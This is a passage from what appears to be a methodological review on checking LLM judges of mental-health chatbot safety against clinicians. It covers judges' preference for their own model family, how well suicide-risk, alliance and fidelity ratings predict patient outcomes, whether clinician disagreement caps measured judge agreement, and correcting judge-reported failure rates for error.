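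An evaluator who sends clinicians only the conversations on which judges disagree will never find the errors that all the judges share. Clinicians also need to read a random sample of the conversations that every judge cleared. *aipsy-judge* makes the related point that comparing judges shows where they differ, but a psychologist's ratings are needed to indicate which judge is closer to correct.

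### Favoring one's own family

A judge may also prefer replies from its own model family, perhaps because their style is familiar. In the medical study, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, while the other three judges put the figure at 30%. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four chatbots when it was the only judge, but third when the study left out each model's ratings of its own replies.

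Part of that difference was general leniency, because GPT-5.5 was also the most generous judge of other companies' models. Having several judges score every chatbot makes it possible to separate the two:

own-family effect = extra credit for its own model − extra credit for other models

Compared with the other judges, GPT-5.5 approved its own replies 16 percentage points more often and the other chatbots' replies about 5 points more often. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves an own-family effect of about 11 points. The adjusted effect was also 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude. GPT-5.5's effect could be due to chance. Across all four models, the preference for own-family replies was stronger than under any of the 23 other ways of pairing judges with chatbots (p = 0.04, the lowest value this test can produce with four judges).

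The same study cites Pombal and colleagues, who found that self-preference persists when judges apply objective criteria and can shift scores by several points on tests like HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. HealthBench's reference judge is an OpenAI model. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses 610 mental health conversations selected from HealthBench. Anyone who uses the reference judge to score OpenAI's chatbots on this subset should therefore repeat the scoring with another company's model.

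Other results count against a strong or universal preference for a judge's own model family. In *CounselBench*, every judge, including the GPT models, rated Gemini's answers above GPT-4's. The GPT judges therefore didn't favor their own family even when the professionals rated the two almost equally (3.26 and 3.28 out of 5). Kamber and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini score replies at 320 points in the therapy sessions. It gave GPT-5.2 an average of 6.53 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 6.47, and rated Claude slightly higher on understanding and interpersonal effectiveness.

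Self-preference can't explain all of the judges' leniency either. Badawi and colleagues still found inflated scores after excluding the ratings that judges gave their own models, and the *CounselBench* judges overlooked toxic language in answers written by human therapists.

Comparing judges from several model families can show that one rates its own family's chatbot unusually highly, but not whether the chatbot deserves those ratings. GPT-5.5 might detect good qualities in its own replies that the other judges miss. Testing this would require clinicians to rate replies from every chatbot without knowing which one wrote them. The evaluator could then use the clinicians' ratings to compare how much each judge overrates its own family's replies and those of other families.

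## Do clinicians' ratings predict what happens to patients?

Anyone who checks an LLM judge against clinicians assumes that the clinicians' ratings are worth matching. One way to test this is to compare the ratings with what later happened to the patients. Ratings of suicide risk predict later attempts only weakly and miss many of the people who go on to harm themselves. Alliance ratings are modestly related to how well therapy works, and fidelity ratings are hardly related to it.

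### Suicide risk ratings and later attempts

*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a study by Bentley, Kennedy and colleagues in *JAMA Psychiatry*. The study covered 89,957 patients in one large American health system. After a structured assessment, clinicians rated each patient's suicide risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers searched the records for emergency visits for a suicide attempt within 90 days, so they would have missed attempts that never led to a recorded visit.

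Accuracy here is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who attempted suicide had received a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Chance level is 0.5. The AUC was 0.77 for outpatients, 0.64 for inpatients and 0.60 for emergency patients. Outpatients may be easier to rank because they vary more. Many have no suicidal thoughts, while a larger share of emergency patients arrive in some kind of crisis.

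A statistical model that combined the 87 items clinicians had recorded during the assessment did better, with AUCs of 0.87, 0.79 and 0.76. The clinicians had therefore written down useful information that their overall ratings didn't fully reflect. This fits the evidence that clinicians agree more about the facts of a case than about the level of risk. (The model had an advantage, since it could learn from the outcomes of thousands of patients.)

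Patients' own answers can also predict suicide attempts better than clinicians' ratings. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared the two among emergency patients. For attempts within one month, the AUC was 0.67 for clinicians' assessments and 0.76 for patients' self-reports. For attempts within six months, it was 0.60 for clinicians' assessments and 0.77 for self-reports.

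An AUC doesn't show how many people a rating misses or how many alarms are false, so researchers report sensitivity, the share of patients with the outcome who had been rated high risk, and positive predictive value, the share of patients rated high risk who go on to have the outcome. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford, Spittal and colleagues) pooled eight evaluations of clinicians who judged risk without a scale or checklist. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025) followed 153,736 American veterans after 269,374 suicide risk evaluations. The veterans' clinicians had a list of warning signs, risk factors and protective factors to consider, but used their own judgment to rate acute and chronic risk as low, intermediate or high.

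*Suicide risk assessment*, a review by Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), describes a meta-analysis by Large and colleagues of 37 studies that combined at least two pieces of information to identify high-risk psychiatric patients. The table shows its results alongside the others. The veterans' figures are calculated from the published counts and are for evaluations rather than people, since one person could have several.

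| Study | Outcome | Follow-up | How common | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodford and colleagues | Mostly self-harm or a suicide attempt | 1 to 24 months | 14% | 31% | 22% |
| Large and colleagues | Suicide | 63 months on average | – | 56% | 5.5% |
| Saulnier and colleagues, high acute risk | Suicide | 30 days | 0.05% | 17% | 0.13% |
| Saulnier and colleagues, high chronic risk | Suicide | 365 days | 0.29% | 20% | 0.62% |

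The ratings have some predictive value. In Woodford and colleagues' analysis, 22% of the patients rated high risk harmed themselves again, compared with about 11% of the rest. Among the veterans, about 1 in 800 evaluations with a high acute risk rating were followed by suicide within 30 days, compared with 1 in 2,600 with a low rating. But low ratings were so much more common that they accounted for 73 of the 144 evaluations followed by suicide within 30 days, while high ratings accounted for 24.

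These figures may understate how well clinicians recognize danger. A high rating often leads to closer care, and if that care prevents a suicide, a correct rating counts as a false alarm. But successful treatment can't explain the deaths that followed low ratings. Some of those patients may have disclosed little to the clinician. Teismann and colleagues cite evidence that 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behavior don't tell anyone. Others may have worsened after the rating, since suicidal thoughts can intensify quickly.

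### Why most alarms are false

Even a much better predictor would raise many false alarms, because suicide attempts are rare in most groups of patients. Suppose a test flags 90% of the people who will attempt suicide in the next 90 days and 10% of those who won't. Among outpatients in the *JAMA Psychiatry* study, 0.12% made a recorded attempt in that time, or 120 out of every 100,000. The test would flag 108 of them, but it would also flag 9,988 of the other 99,880, so only about 1% of the alarms would be correct.

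Among emergency patients, 2.4% attempted suicide. In 100,000 such patients, the same test would flag 2,160 of the 2,400 who would attempt suicide and 9,760 of the others, so 18% of its flags would be correct. The test is equally sensitive and specific in both groups, and only the base rate differs.

Predicting suicide over a shorter period produces more false alarms for each correct prediction, because fewer people die in a week than in a year. Teismann and colleagues modeled this for patients discharged from psychiatric hospitals, using a sensitivity of 56% from Large and colleagues and a specificity of 79%. They estimated about 77 false alarms per correct prediction over a year, 660 over a week and roughly 4,600 over a day. Yet a clinician deciding whether to admit someone, or a chatbot developer deciding when to interrupt a conversation, is usually concerned with the next hours or days.

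With a common outcome, a mediocre predictor can look much better. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* concerns patients in treatment for nonsuicidal self-injury, about half of whom injured themselves again during follow-up. The clinicians' AUC was only 0.65, but about two-thirds of the patients they expected to self-injure did so. (The paper gives a positive predictive value of 61%. It appears to have counted the absence of self-injury as the positive result, because clinicians predicted self-injury for only 51 patients, too few to fit the published sensitivity and specificity.)

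The meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found that these algorithms predict no better than traditional risk scales. They missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm, classing them as low risk. Most of the pooled studies were of poor quality, but the higher AUCs in the *JAMA Psychiatry* study still don't show that a model can identify the individuals who need help.

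England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. Teismann and colleagues agree, and propose that clinicians ask what is driving a patient's crisis, how severe it is now, and whether the patient can make decisions about their own safety.

### Does a good alliance lead to a good outcome?

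Clients with a stronger therapeutic alliance tend to do better. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 independent samples with about 30,000 clients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy. If scores are normally distributed, then in about 59% of pairs of clients, the one with the stronger alliance has the better outcome. The correlation was almost the same for internet-based therapy (0.275, from 23 samples). Earlier meta-analyses had found correlations of 0.21 to 0.29.

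The correlation between alliance and outcome was similar whether clients, therapists or observers rated the alliance. This is surprising because these groups agree so poorly with each other. Each group may notice something different that matters. The similarity also means that the correlation can't come entirely from clients rating both their therapist and their own progress favorably, although many of the studies relied on clients for both ratings.

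Researchers still dispute whether the alliance causes the improvement. A client may warm to the therapist because they started sleeping better after two sessions. *The D\*Phase-study*, a plan for a trial of depression treatments, notes that few rigorous studies have established which comes first. *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful* objects that studies that simply correlate alliance with improvement don't account for another possibility, that some clients form good relationships easily and are likely to recover anyway.

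That study tried to remove the influence of such differences with an instrumental variable analysis. The method relies on variation in treatment that doesn't stem from the patients' own prospects, such as variation created by random assignment. The study found that therapy helped patients when the alliance was good and could harm them when it was poor. If that is right, the alliance itself affects outcomes, at least for people with early psychosis. But the method depends on assumptions that researchers can't fully test.

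Studies that repeatedly measure alliance and symptoms give mixed results. *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, a trial of therapist training, cites a recent meta-analysis which found that, early in treatment, alliance and symptoms each predicted later changes in the other. *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder* reviews a narrower set of studies. Most found that a better alliance predicted improvement, but in some the effect was entirely explained by clients doing their exposure exercises, in which they face what they fear. The recent studies with the most frequent ratings found no effect of alliance on symptoms.

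If clients feel closer to their therapist because they are recovering, rather than the other way around, a chatbot trained to score well on alliance could raise its score by seeming warmer without helping anyone. The rating would still help identify clients who are doing badly.

### Why does fidelity predict so little?

The standard reference on treatment fidelity, a 2010 meta-analysis by Webb and colleagues, found that adherence and competence each had a near-zero average relationship with outcome. Some studies do find a relationship. For example, *Treatment specific competence predicts outcome in cognitive therapy for social anxiety disorder* reports a positive link between competence and outcome.

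Unreliable ratings are part of the explanation, because random error weakens any correlation. If outcomes are measured perfectly, the expected correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings)

If the true correlation between competence and outcome were 0.30 and the ratings had a reliability of 0.60, close to the figure researchers still quote for the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, the observed correlation would be about 0.23. Unreliability of that size would therefore weaken the observed correlation but not eliminate it.

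Restricted range can lower the observed correlation even more. Trials usually select and supervise their therapists, so few of them are bad. Suppose true competence varies half as widely in a trial as among therapists in general, as measured by the standard deviation. The true correlation within the trial falls from 0.30 to about 0.16. The reliability of the ratings also falls, from 0.60 to about 0.27, because the therapists are more alike. The observed correlation is then only 0.08. A meta-analysis of such trials could find almost no correlation even if clients do much better with good therapists than with poor ones.

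Therapists also adapt to their clients. When a client is struggling, a therapist may follow the manual more closely or sensibly set it aside, and either response can distort the relationship between adherence and outcome. The client's behavior can also affect the competence rating, since a cooperative client makes a therapist look skillful. Raters using the revised British scale have to allow for this, but they may not do so accurately.

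Another possible explanation is that following a particular manual matters little as long as the therapist offers some credible treatment. The near-zero average is consistent with each of these explanations. A study could distinguish between them by including therapists who range from poor to excellent, assigning clients to them at random and having several raters score each session.

### Ratings of chatbot replies and harm to users

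VERA-MH, K-Bench and *SAFE-Teen* used simulated users, so they don't test whether people come to more harm after receiving failing replies than after receiving passing ones. *CounselBench* used real people's questions but didn't track what happened to those people.

Following real users would not by itself show whether poorly rated replies harm them. Under the VERA-MH rubric, a chatbot can be marked down for missing a risk only if the user shows signs of one. Users whose chatbot missed a risk would therefore have been in more danger to begin with, and would probably fare worse on average even if the replies had made no difference.

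An experiment could avoid this bias, but it would need many participants because the outcomes are rare. Suppose 0.12% of users attempt suicide within 90 days, as among the outpatients in the *JAMA Psychiatry* study, and poor replies double that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 20,000 users in each group. Researchers also couldn't ethically give half the users replies they believed to be dangerous.

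A smaller experiment could compare two kinds of reply that clinicians consider defensible. For example, the clinicians who disagreed about the sleepless woman in effect made different predictions about whether a crisis number or an open question would help her more. Researchers could randomly assign consenting users to one kind of reply or the other, with human support available, and record who kept talking and who contacted a service. If 20% sought help after one kind and 25% after the other, about 1,100 users per group would be enough to detect the difference. This would test a specific rubric rule, although seeking help is only a step toward being safer.

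### Judging conduct without predicting the outcome

A rating can be useful without predicting what will happen to a particular person, because it may measure whether a reply was acceptable given the information the chatbot had. The outcome is a poor guide to that. The sleepless woman may be well a month later even if the chatbot was wrong not to ask about suicide, and she might die even if it did everything a good clinician would have done.

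Teismann and colleagues explain that legal standards typically require a clinician to assess the patient carefully and act reasonably on what was knowable at the time, not to predict suicide. They also describe a precautionary argument for acting on serious suicidal thoughts even when nobody can estimate the probability of death. Doctors similarly treat chest pain according to how serious it appears rather than by forecasting which patients will die.

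This is a good defense of items such as whether the chatbot asked about suicide or offered a route to human help. But a rubric still needs evidence that the actions it requires improve outcomes across many people, even though that evidence can't confirm each rating. If the required actions generally made no difference, or drove people away, a chatbot could follow the rubric perfectly without protecting anyone.

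Some of that evidence exists for care by human professionals. Teismann and colleagues cite studies in which brief safety planning, where a patient and clinician agree on what to do in a crisis, reduced repeat suicide attempts, even in emergency departments. A rubric that rewards a chatbot for helping a user make such a plan therefore has some support. But the plan may not work as well when a chatbot proposes it, because users may take it less seriously and nobody may follow up.

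Severity labels need more care than items about conduct. When raters using K-Bench call a user's suicide risk "high", the label can describe what the user has said about thoughts, plans and intent, and so can help the raters judge whether the chatbot's response was proportionate. But a company that used the same label to decide which users should get human help would be using it as a prediction, which NICE advises against.

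## Does human disagreement set a ceiling for an automated judge?

Disagreement among clinicians limits how often an automated judge can agree with them, but not how accurate the judge can be. When the judge is right and a clinician is wrong, their ratings are still counted as a mismatch. A judge can agree with a clinician more often than two clinicians agree with each other, although researchers often treat agreement between clinicians as the ceiling. A perfect judge would disagree with a clinician only when the clinician was wrong, whereas an error by either of two clinicians can make them disagree.

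### The limit on measured agreement

Suppose every conversation has a true score, and each clinician's rating is that score plus a random error. If the true scores have variance V and the reliability, which the single-rater ICC estimates, is r, the ratings have variance V / r. A perfect judge always gives the true score, so its correlation with one clinician is V / (√V × √(V / r)), which simplifies to

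maximum correlation with one rater = √r

Averaging the ratings of k clinicians cancels some of their errors and raises the limit:

maximum correlation with the mean of k raters = √(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

The table applies these formulas to three psychiatrists' ratings of chatbot replies in the study by Jafari and colleagues. The last column shows how many raters it would take for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.80.

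| Scale | Single-rater ICC | Limit, one rater | Limit, mean of three | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 42 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 18 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 10 |
| All eight scales pooled | 0.269 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 11 |

A judge that correlated at 0.50 with one of these psychiatrists would be nearly perfect by the pooled figure, though its developer might conclude that it had failed. The pooled ICC is higher than the average for the eight scales (0.21), probably because it counts differences between scales as differences between items. On a typical scale, the limit on correlation with one psychiatrist would be about 0.46.

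The gain from averaging depends on how reliable a single rater is. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored chatbot replies over a series of days. For the stage of recognition a chatbot had reached, the ICC was 0.82 for one rater and 0.95 for the average of four. For psychoeducation, it rose from 0.28 to 0.61, which raises the limit for a perfect judge from 0.53 to 0.78.

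TherapyGym reports an average correlation of 0.56 between a judge and CBT experts, and 0.61 between the experts themselves. If 0.61 is the experts' reliability, the formula implies that an expert's scores would correlate with the true scores at about 0.78, which is also the highest correlation a perfect judge could have reached with one expert. Dividing 0.56 by 0.78 gives an estimated correlation of 0.72 between the judge and the true scores, so the judge does somewhat worse than an expert, though the small sample makes both estimates rough.

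### Strict raters and shared errors

Jafari and colleagues' ICC counts a rater's overall strictness as error. That makes sense when different clinicians read different conversations, because a conversation's score then depends partly on who read it. But if one psychiatrist rates everything, their strictness doesn't affect the correlation with a judge, and the limit in the table is too low.

The difference in strictness is large for boundaries, where psychiatrist C's average was 1.7 points below A's. The published averages and score counts suggest that an ICC that ignored differences in strictness would be roughly 0.2 to 0.3 instead of 0.087. The limit with one psychiatrist would then be about 0.45 to 0.55, and 10 to 16 raters would be enough for a reliability of 0.80. The figure of 42 raters applies if a separate random group scores each reply.

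Strictness matters again when a developer needs the scores themselves, for example to decide whether a chatbot passes. In Badawi and colleagues' study, no judge's ICC for safety or relevance was above 0.28 when differences in strictness counted as error. Taking a panel's median score can reduce the effect of one unusual rater. In the delusion study, one of the four raters gave an average recognition score of 2.47, while the others' averages were between 2.09 and 2.21. The researchers note that medians absorb this difference.

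A judge can exceed the limit if it shares a rater's errors. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports an example from brain recordings that doctors classify as normal or abnormal. On a dataset labeled by one team, the models agreed with the labels more often than experts had agreed with each other in earlier studies. A model can learn to reproduce one team's rating habits. On a second dataset, the researchers expected a ceiling close to normal expert agreement, and their models approached the upper end of the 82% to 88% that earlier studies had reported. A safety judge tuned on the ratings of a few clinicians from one company could also exceed the limit by learning how those clinicians rate, and other clinicians might agree with it less often.

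### A consensus is easier to match than a colleague

A consensus of clinicians contains fewer errors than a single clinician's ratings. A judge that is no more accurate than a single clinician can therefore agree with the consensus more often than clinicians agree with each other.

Suppose three clinicians answer yes/no questions, each is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

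0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%

The majority of the three is right more often than any one of them:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 93.9%

A judge that is also right 85% of the time will match that majority on

0.85 × 0.939 + 0.15 × 0.061 = 80.7%

of the questions. The judge appears to be about six percentage points better than the clinicians, although it is exactly as accurate as they are. A judge that was right only 78% of the time would match the majority about as often as the clinicians matched each other.

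Vowels and colleagues make this comparison in K-Bench and conclude that their judge applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did. The next table estimates how often an additional clinician, as accurate as the others, would have matched the consensus. These estimates are calculated from the study's published figures for agreement between clinicians, using the same assumptions as the example, and do not appear in the study itself.

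| Part of the rubric | Clinician pairs agree | One more clinician and consensus (estimated) | Judge and consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical judgment | 98.2% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Exploring the risk | 82.1% | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Five other dimensions | 92.3% | 95.6% | 99.0% |
| All of these together | 89.4% | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| Severity of suicide risk | 65.7% | 74% to 77% | 77.5% |

Almost all of the judge's apparent advantage disappears. The judge still does better than an extra clinician on the parts of the rubric where nearly every conversation probably has the same answer, but it does slightly worse on risk exploration, which separates good chatbots from bad ones.

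The estimates are approximate. Many K-Bench items also allow the answer "partly", which could raise the overall estimate from 93.6% to about 94.1%. Some conversations had more than three raters, and the researchers settled ties themselves. The range for suicide severity depends on how often they settled ties correctly. It also assumes that a mistaken clinician is equally likely to choose any wrong level, although most disagreements were between neighboring levels.

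The opposite mistake is to compare a judge with a clinician whose own vote helped form the consensus. In the 85% example, each clinician matches the majority of the three on 87.3% of questions, because that majority includes their own answer. An equally accurate judge matches it on only 80.7%, so the judge would look worse than the clinicians.

### Fairer comparisons

The simplest fair comparison is to measure the judge's agreement with each clinician separately, on the same items. In the example, the judge would agree with each clinician 74.5% of the time, as often as the clinicians agree with each other. Recalculating alpha with the judge added to the panel serves the same purpose. In Bentley and colleagues' study, GPT-4o did about as well as another clinician by either method.

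Using the same items matters because some samples are harder to rate than others. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026) tested whether language models abandon their positions when a user makes philosophical arguments against them. Kappa between the automated judge and a human rater was 0.51 on 152 items, while kappa between two people was only 0.40 on a subset of 30. On those same 30 items, the judge's kappas with the two people were 0.41 and 0.47. The judge still agreed with each person at least as well as they agreed with each other, but the margin was smaller, and 30 items are too few to establish that the judge was better than a second person.

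*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) develops a formal test from the idea of leaving one rater out. The test requires at least three human raters, and in most of the paper's experiments it needed 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one rater aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters. Ties count for both. The judge beats that rater if its share of wins and ties is significantly greater than the rater's share minus a chosen margin. The researcher repeats this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

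The margin reflects the higher cost of human ratings, and Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. A margin of 0.2 is very generous for a safety judge. The test's definition implies that if clinicians are right 85% of the time on yes/no items, a judge that is right only about 57% of the time can pass with enough items. With a margin of 0.05, the judge would have to be right at least 78% of the time.

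In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, which is close to counseling, four experts assessed the emotional support that language models gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed overall and beat three of the four experts, although it matched the experts' majority answer on only 63% of items. When the ten qualities were tested separately, every model passed on sensitivity, but no model passed on four of the others. Calderon and colleagues note that the models tended to struggle where a rating required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. A safety judge should therefore have to pass on each criterion separately.

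*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to studies in which different people rate different items, as in VERA-MH and K-Bench. The procedure draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and takes three human ratings of each. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and recalculates alpha. After many repetitions, the judge passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%. In the 85% example, a judge would have to be right about 80% of the time to pass, which is much stricter than the earlier test with a margin of 0.2.

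Omar and colleagues applied their test to 18 language models and 20 datasets covering text, images, audio and video. Even with the best prompt for each combination, judges passed in only 95 of 201 cases. On one dataset about loneliness, the human raters had an alpha of 0.90 but no judge passed, so high human agreement doesn't guarantee a good judge. On another dataset, human ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations had an alpha of 0.20, and replacing a human rating with the judge's lowered agreement for 10 of the 11 judges.

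The test becomes meaningless when people hardly agree. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but sometimes did when it was lower, so they recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Of the eight scales in the psychiatrists' study, only active listening reaches that level. Six are below 0.1, and a judge that passed on those might be no better than one that answered at random.

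### A judge can be more accurate than its raters

In the 85% example, a perfect judge would match one clinician on 85% of questions and the majority on 93.9%. Both figures are below 100% only because the clinicians make errors. Yet many researchers have treated agreement between raters as the highest score a model can reach. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, proposes that this agreement approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

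Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this claim with simulations. Two simulated raters gave yes/no labels that depended partly on a property of each item and partly on chance. Each labeled half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels. On 100 new items, the raters had a kappa of 0.16 with each other, while the model's average kappa with them was 0.35. The model did better because it always gave the answer it had learned was more likely for each item, which avoided the raters' random errors.

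This result is consistent with the formula for the maximum correlation. If 0.16 is the raters' reliability, the limit for a perfect judge is √0.16 = 0.40, and the model's 0.35 is below that. (Kappa and correlation are nearly the same here because the raters said yes about equally often.) Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems that agreed with human raters more than the raters agreed with each other.

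The model in the simulation had all the information that influenced the raters. In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the raters different thresholds for saying yes, made them more consistent, and hid some of their information from the model. The model still did better than the raters under many of these conditions, but it did worse when too much of their information was hidden. The language model that rated the German helpline chats from excerpts had a similar disadvantage.

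*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that if labels are only 60% certain, even the best classifier can be expected to score only about 60%, and has almost no chance of scoring above 80% on 100 or more items. Scores may then fail to distinguish experts from nonexperts. This limit applies to measured accuracy, so it doesn't contradict Richie and colleagues, but it is a practical problem. If clinicians are right 60% of the time, a perfect judge would match one of them on 60% of yes/no items, and another clinician would match on 52%. On 100 items, each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so a developer could easily miss the perfect judge's advantage.

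Agreement with clinicians can also underestimate a judge's accuracy when the clinicians' labels are fairly good. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) gives a lower bound on a model's true accuracy, and the model's accuracy against combined human labels is a special case of it. On yes/no items, this bound holds if the judge is better than chance and its errors are independent of the raters' errors. It fails if the judge and raters tend to make the same mistakes, because a shared mistake, such as overlooking an indirect reference to suicide, counts as agreement.

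A safety judge could therefore be more accurate than the clinicians who test it, most plausibly on factual items. A tired clinician might miss the one line in a long conversation where the chatbot asked about suicide, while a judge might find it every time. But agreement figures alone can't prove that the judge is more accurate because, as Caban points out, they measure its consistency with the clinicians, not its correctness. Someone would have to reread the conversations where the judge and the clinicians disagree and check what the chatbot wrote.

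### Judges do better where people agree

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared automated judges with people on items that differed in how much the people agreed. Its dataset, UPHELD, consists of conversations that professional scriptwriters wrote about everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or fixing a printer. For each of about 30,000 possible next messages, most of them written by language models, five people judged whether the message was a reasonable reply, comparing it with what the scriptwriter had written. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33.

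| Raters who chose the most common answer | Agreement with yes/no judge | Agreement with 1-to-5 judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| All 5 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement reflects an item's difficulty. Difficulty probably explains part of the judge's lower agreement with humans on items where raters split, but some of the drop would appear even if every item were equally difficult. Suppose five raters and a judge are each independently right 85% of the time on yes/no items. When all five raters agree, their answer is almost certainly right, and the judge matches it 85% of the time. When they split three to two, the majority answer is right only 85% of the time, and the judge matches it 74.5% of the time. The judge's agreement falls because the majority answer is less reliable, even though the judge is equally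 accurate in both cases.

Either way, a judge will look better if the items on which clinicians disagree are left out, as the most disputed cases were in the *SAFE-Teen* comparison. UPHELD doesn't involve counseling, so the effect of unreliable labels may be larger or smaller in counseling transcripts, but it should be present in any dataset.

### When there is no single true score

All these calculations assume that each item has one true score and that clinicians differ only because of errors. Jafari and colleagues argue that their psychiatrists also differed because they held different standards for a good reply. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, argues more broadly that machine learning usually assumes a single correct answer and treats variation between people as noise.

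The formula's limit does not restrict how well a judge can match a particular group of clinicians. Suppose half of all clinicians put safety first and half put engagement first, with perfect agreement within each group and no correlation between the two groups' scores. The average correlation between two clinicians picked at random is then about 0.5, so the formula gives a limit of √0.5 = 0.71 for a "perfect" judge. That judge gives every reply the average of the two groups' scores, so it correlates at 0.71 with every clinician but matches neither group's standard. Another judge could follow the safety-first clinicians exactly and correlate at 1 with them and at 0 with the others.

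Adding more raters doesn't solve this problem. Under the formula, the panel's reliability would approach 1, but only because the average of the two groups becomes more precise. Similarly, 42 psychiatrists could produce a stable score for boundaries that lay between A's standard and C's. If 42 clinicians rated the sleepless woman's conversation, we would learn how many think the chatbot should have asked about suicide, but not whether they are right.

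The alternative annotator test has the same limitation. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test gives the majority answer on every item, or the average if the ratings are numerical. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different standards, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. A judge could therefore pass while consistently ignoring a reasonable minority view among clinicians.

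Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group if a judge is supposed to represent all of them, which requires at least three ratings per item from every group. This is impossible with the psychiatrists' data because only one psychiatrist represented each of the three outlooks. If researchers don't know which group each rater belongs to, they can use a stricter version of the test that also fails a judge for making the ratings agree too much. Such a judge might be more accurate than the clinicians, but its ratings might also obscure a real difference of opinion, and researchers can't tell which from the agreement figures alone.

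## How far does judge error distort a safety score?

A developer's published safety score is often the share of conversations that an LLM judge flagged as harmful. If the chatbot seldom fails, that share can be several times too high even when the judge is correct in about 95% of cases. Evaluators can use expert ratings to adjust for the judge's errors, but they may need nearly as many ratings as they would without a judge.

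### False alarms outnumber failures

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80, close to that of the VERA-MH judges, and a specificity of 0.95. It scores 10,000 conversations with a chatbot that fails in 2% of them.

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The evaluator would report a failure rate of 6.5%, and only a quarter of the flags would be right. In general:

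reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

For a chatbot that fails in 4% of conversations, the formula gives a reported rate of 8.0%. This is only 1.2 times the first chatbot's reported rate, even though this chatbot fails twice as often. A chatbot that never failed would still have a reported rate of 5%.

With this judge, the raw score overstates any true rate below 20% and understates any true rate above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this crossover point, where false alarms and misses cancel out.

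Missed failures and false alarms also distort comparisons differently. If two chatbots had true failure rates of 2% and 4%, a judge that missed half of all failures but never raised a false alarm would report 1% and 2%. Both rates would be too low, but the second would still be twice the first.

### Correcting the rate

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that works equally well for judges. It solves the formula above for the true rate:

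true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first chatbot, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags carry no information.

The correction is exact only if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, and the evaluator has to estimate them from conversations that experts have also rated. If the judge caught 80 of 100 conversations that experts identified as harmful, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 71% to 87%, and the corrected failure rate could be from 1.8% to 2.3%. If it caught eight of only ten, the interval widens to between 49% and 94%, and the corrected rate could be from 1.7% to 3.4%.

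Uncertainty about specificity matters more when harm is rare, because nearly all the conversations are harmless. If the judge cleared 95 of 100 harmless conversations, its specificity could be anywhere from 89% to 98%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 5.5%. The next table uses Lee and colleagues' formula, which combines all the sources of uncertainty, for a hypothetical judge that flagged 650 of 10,000 conversations and had an observed sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95.

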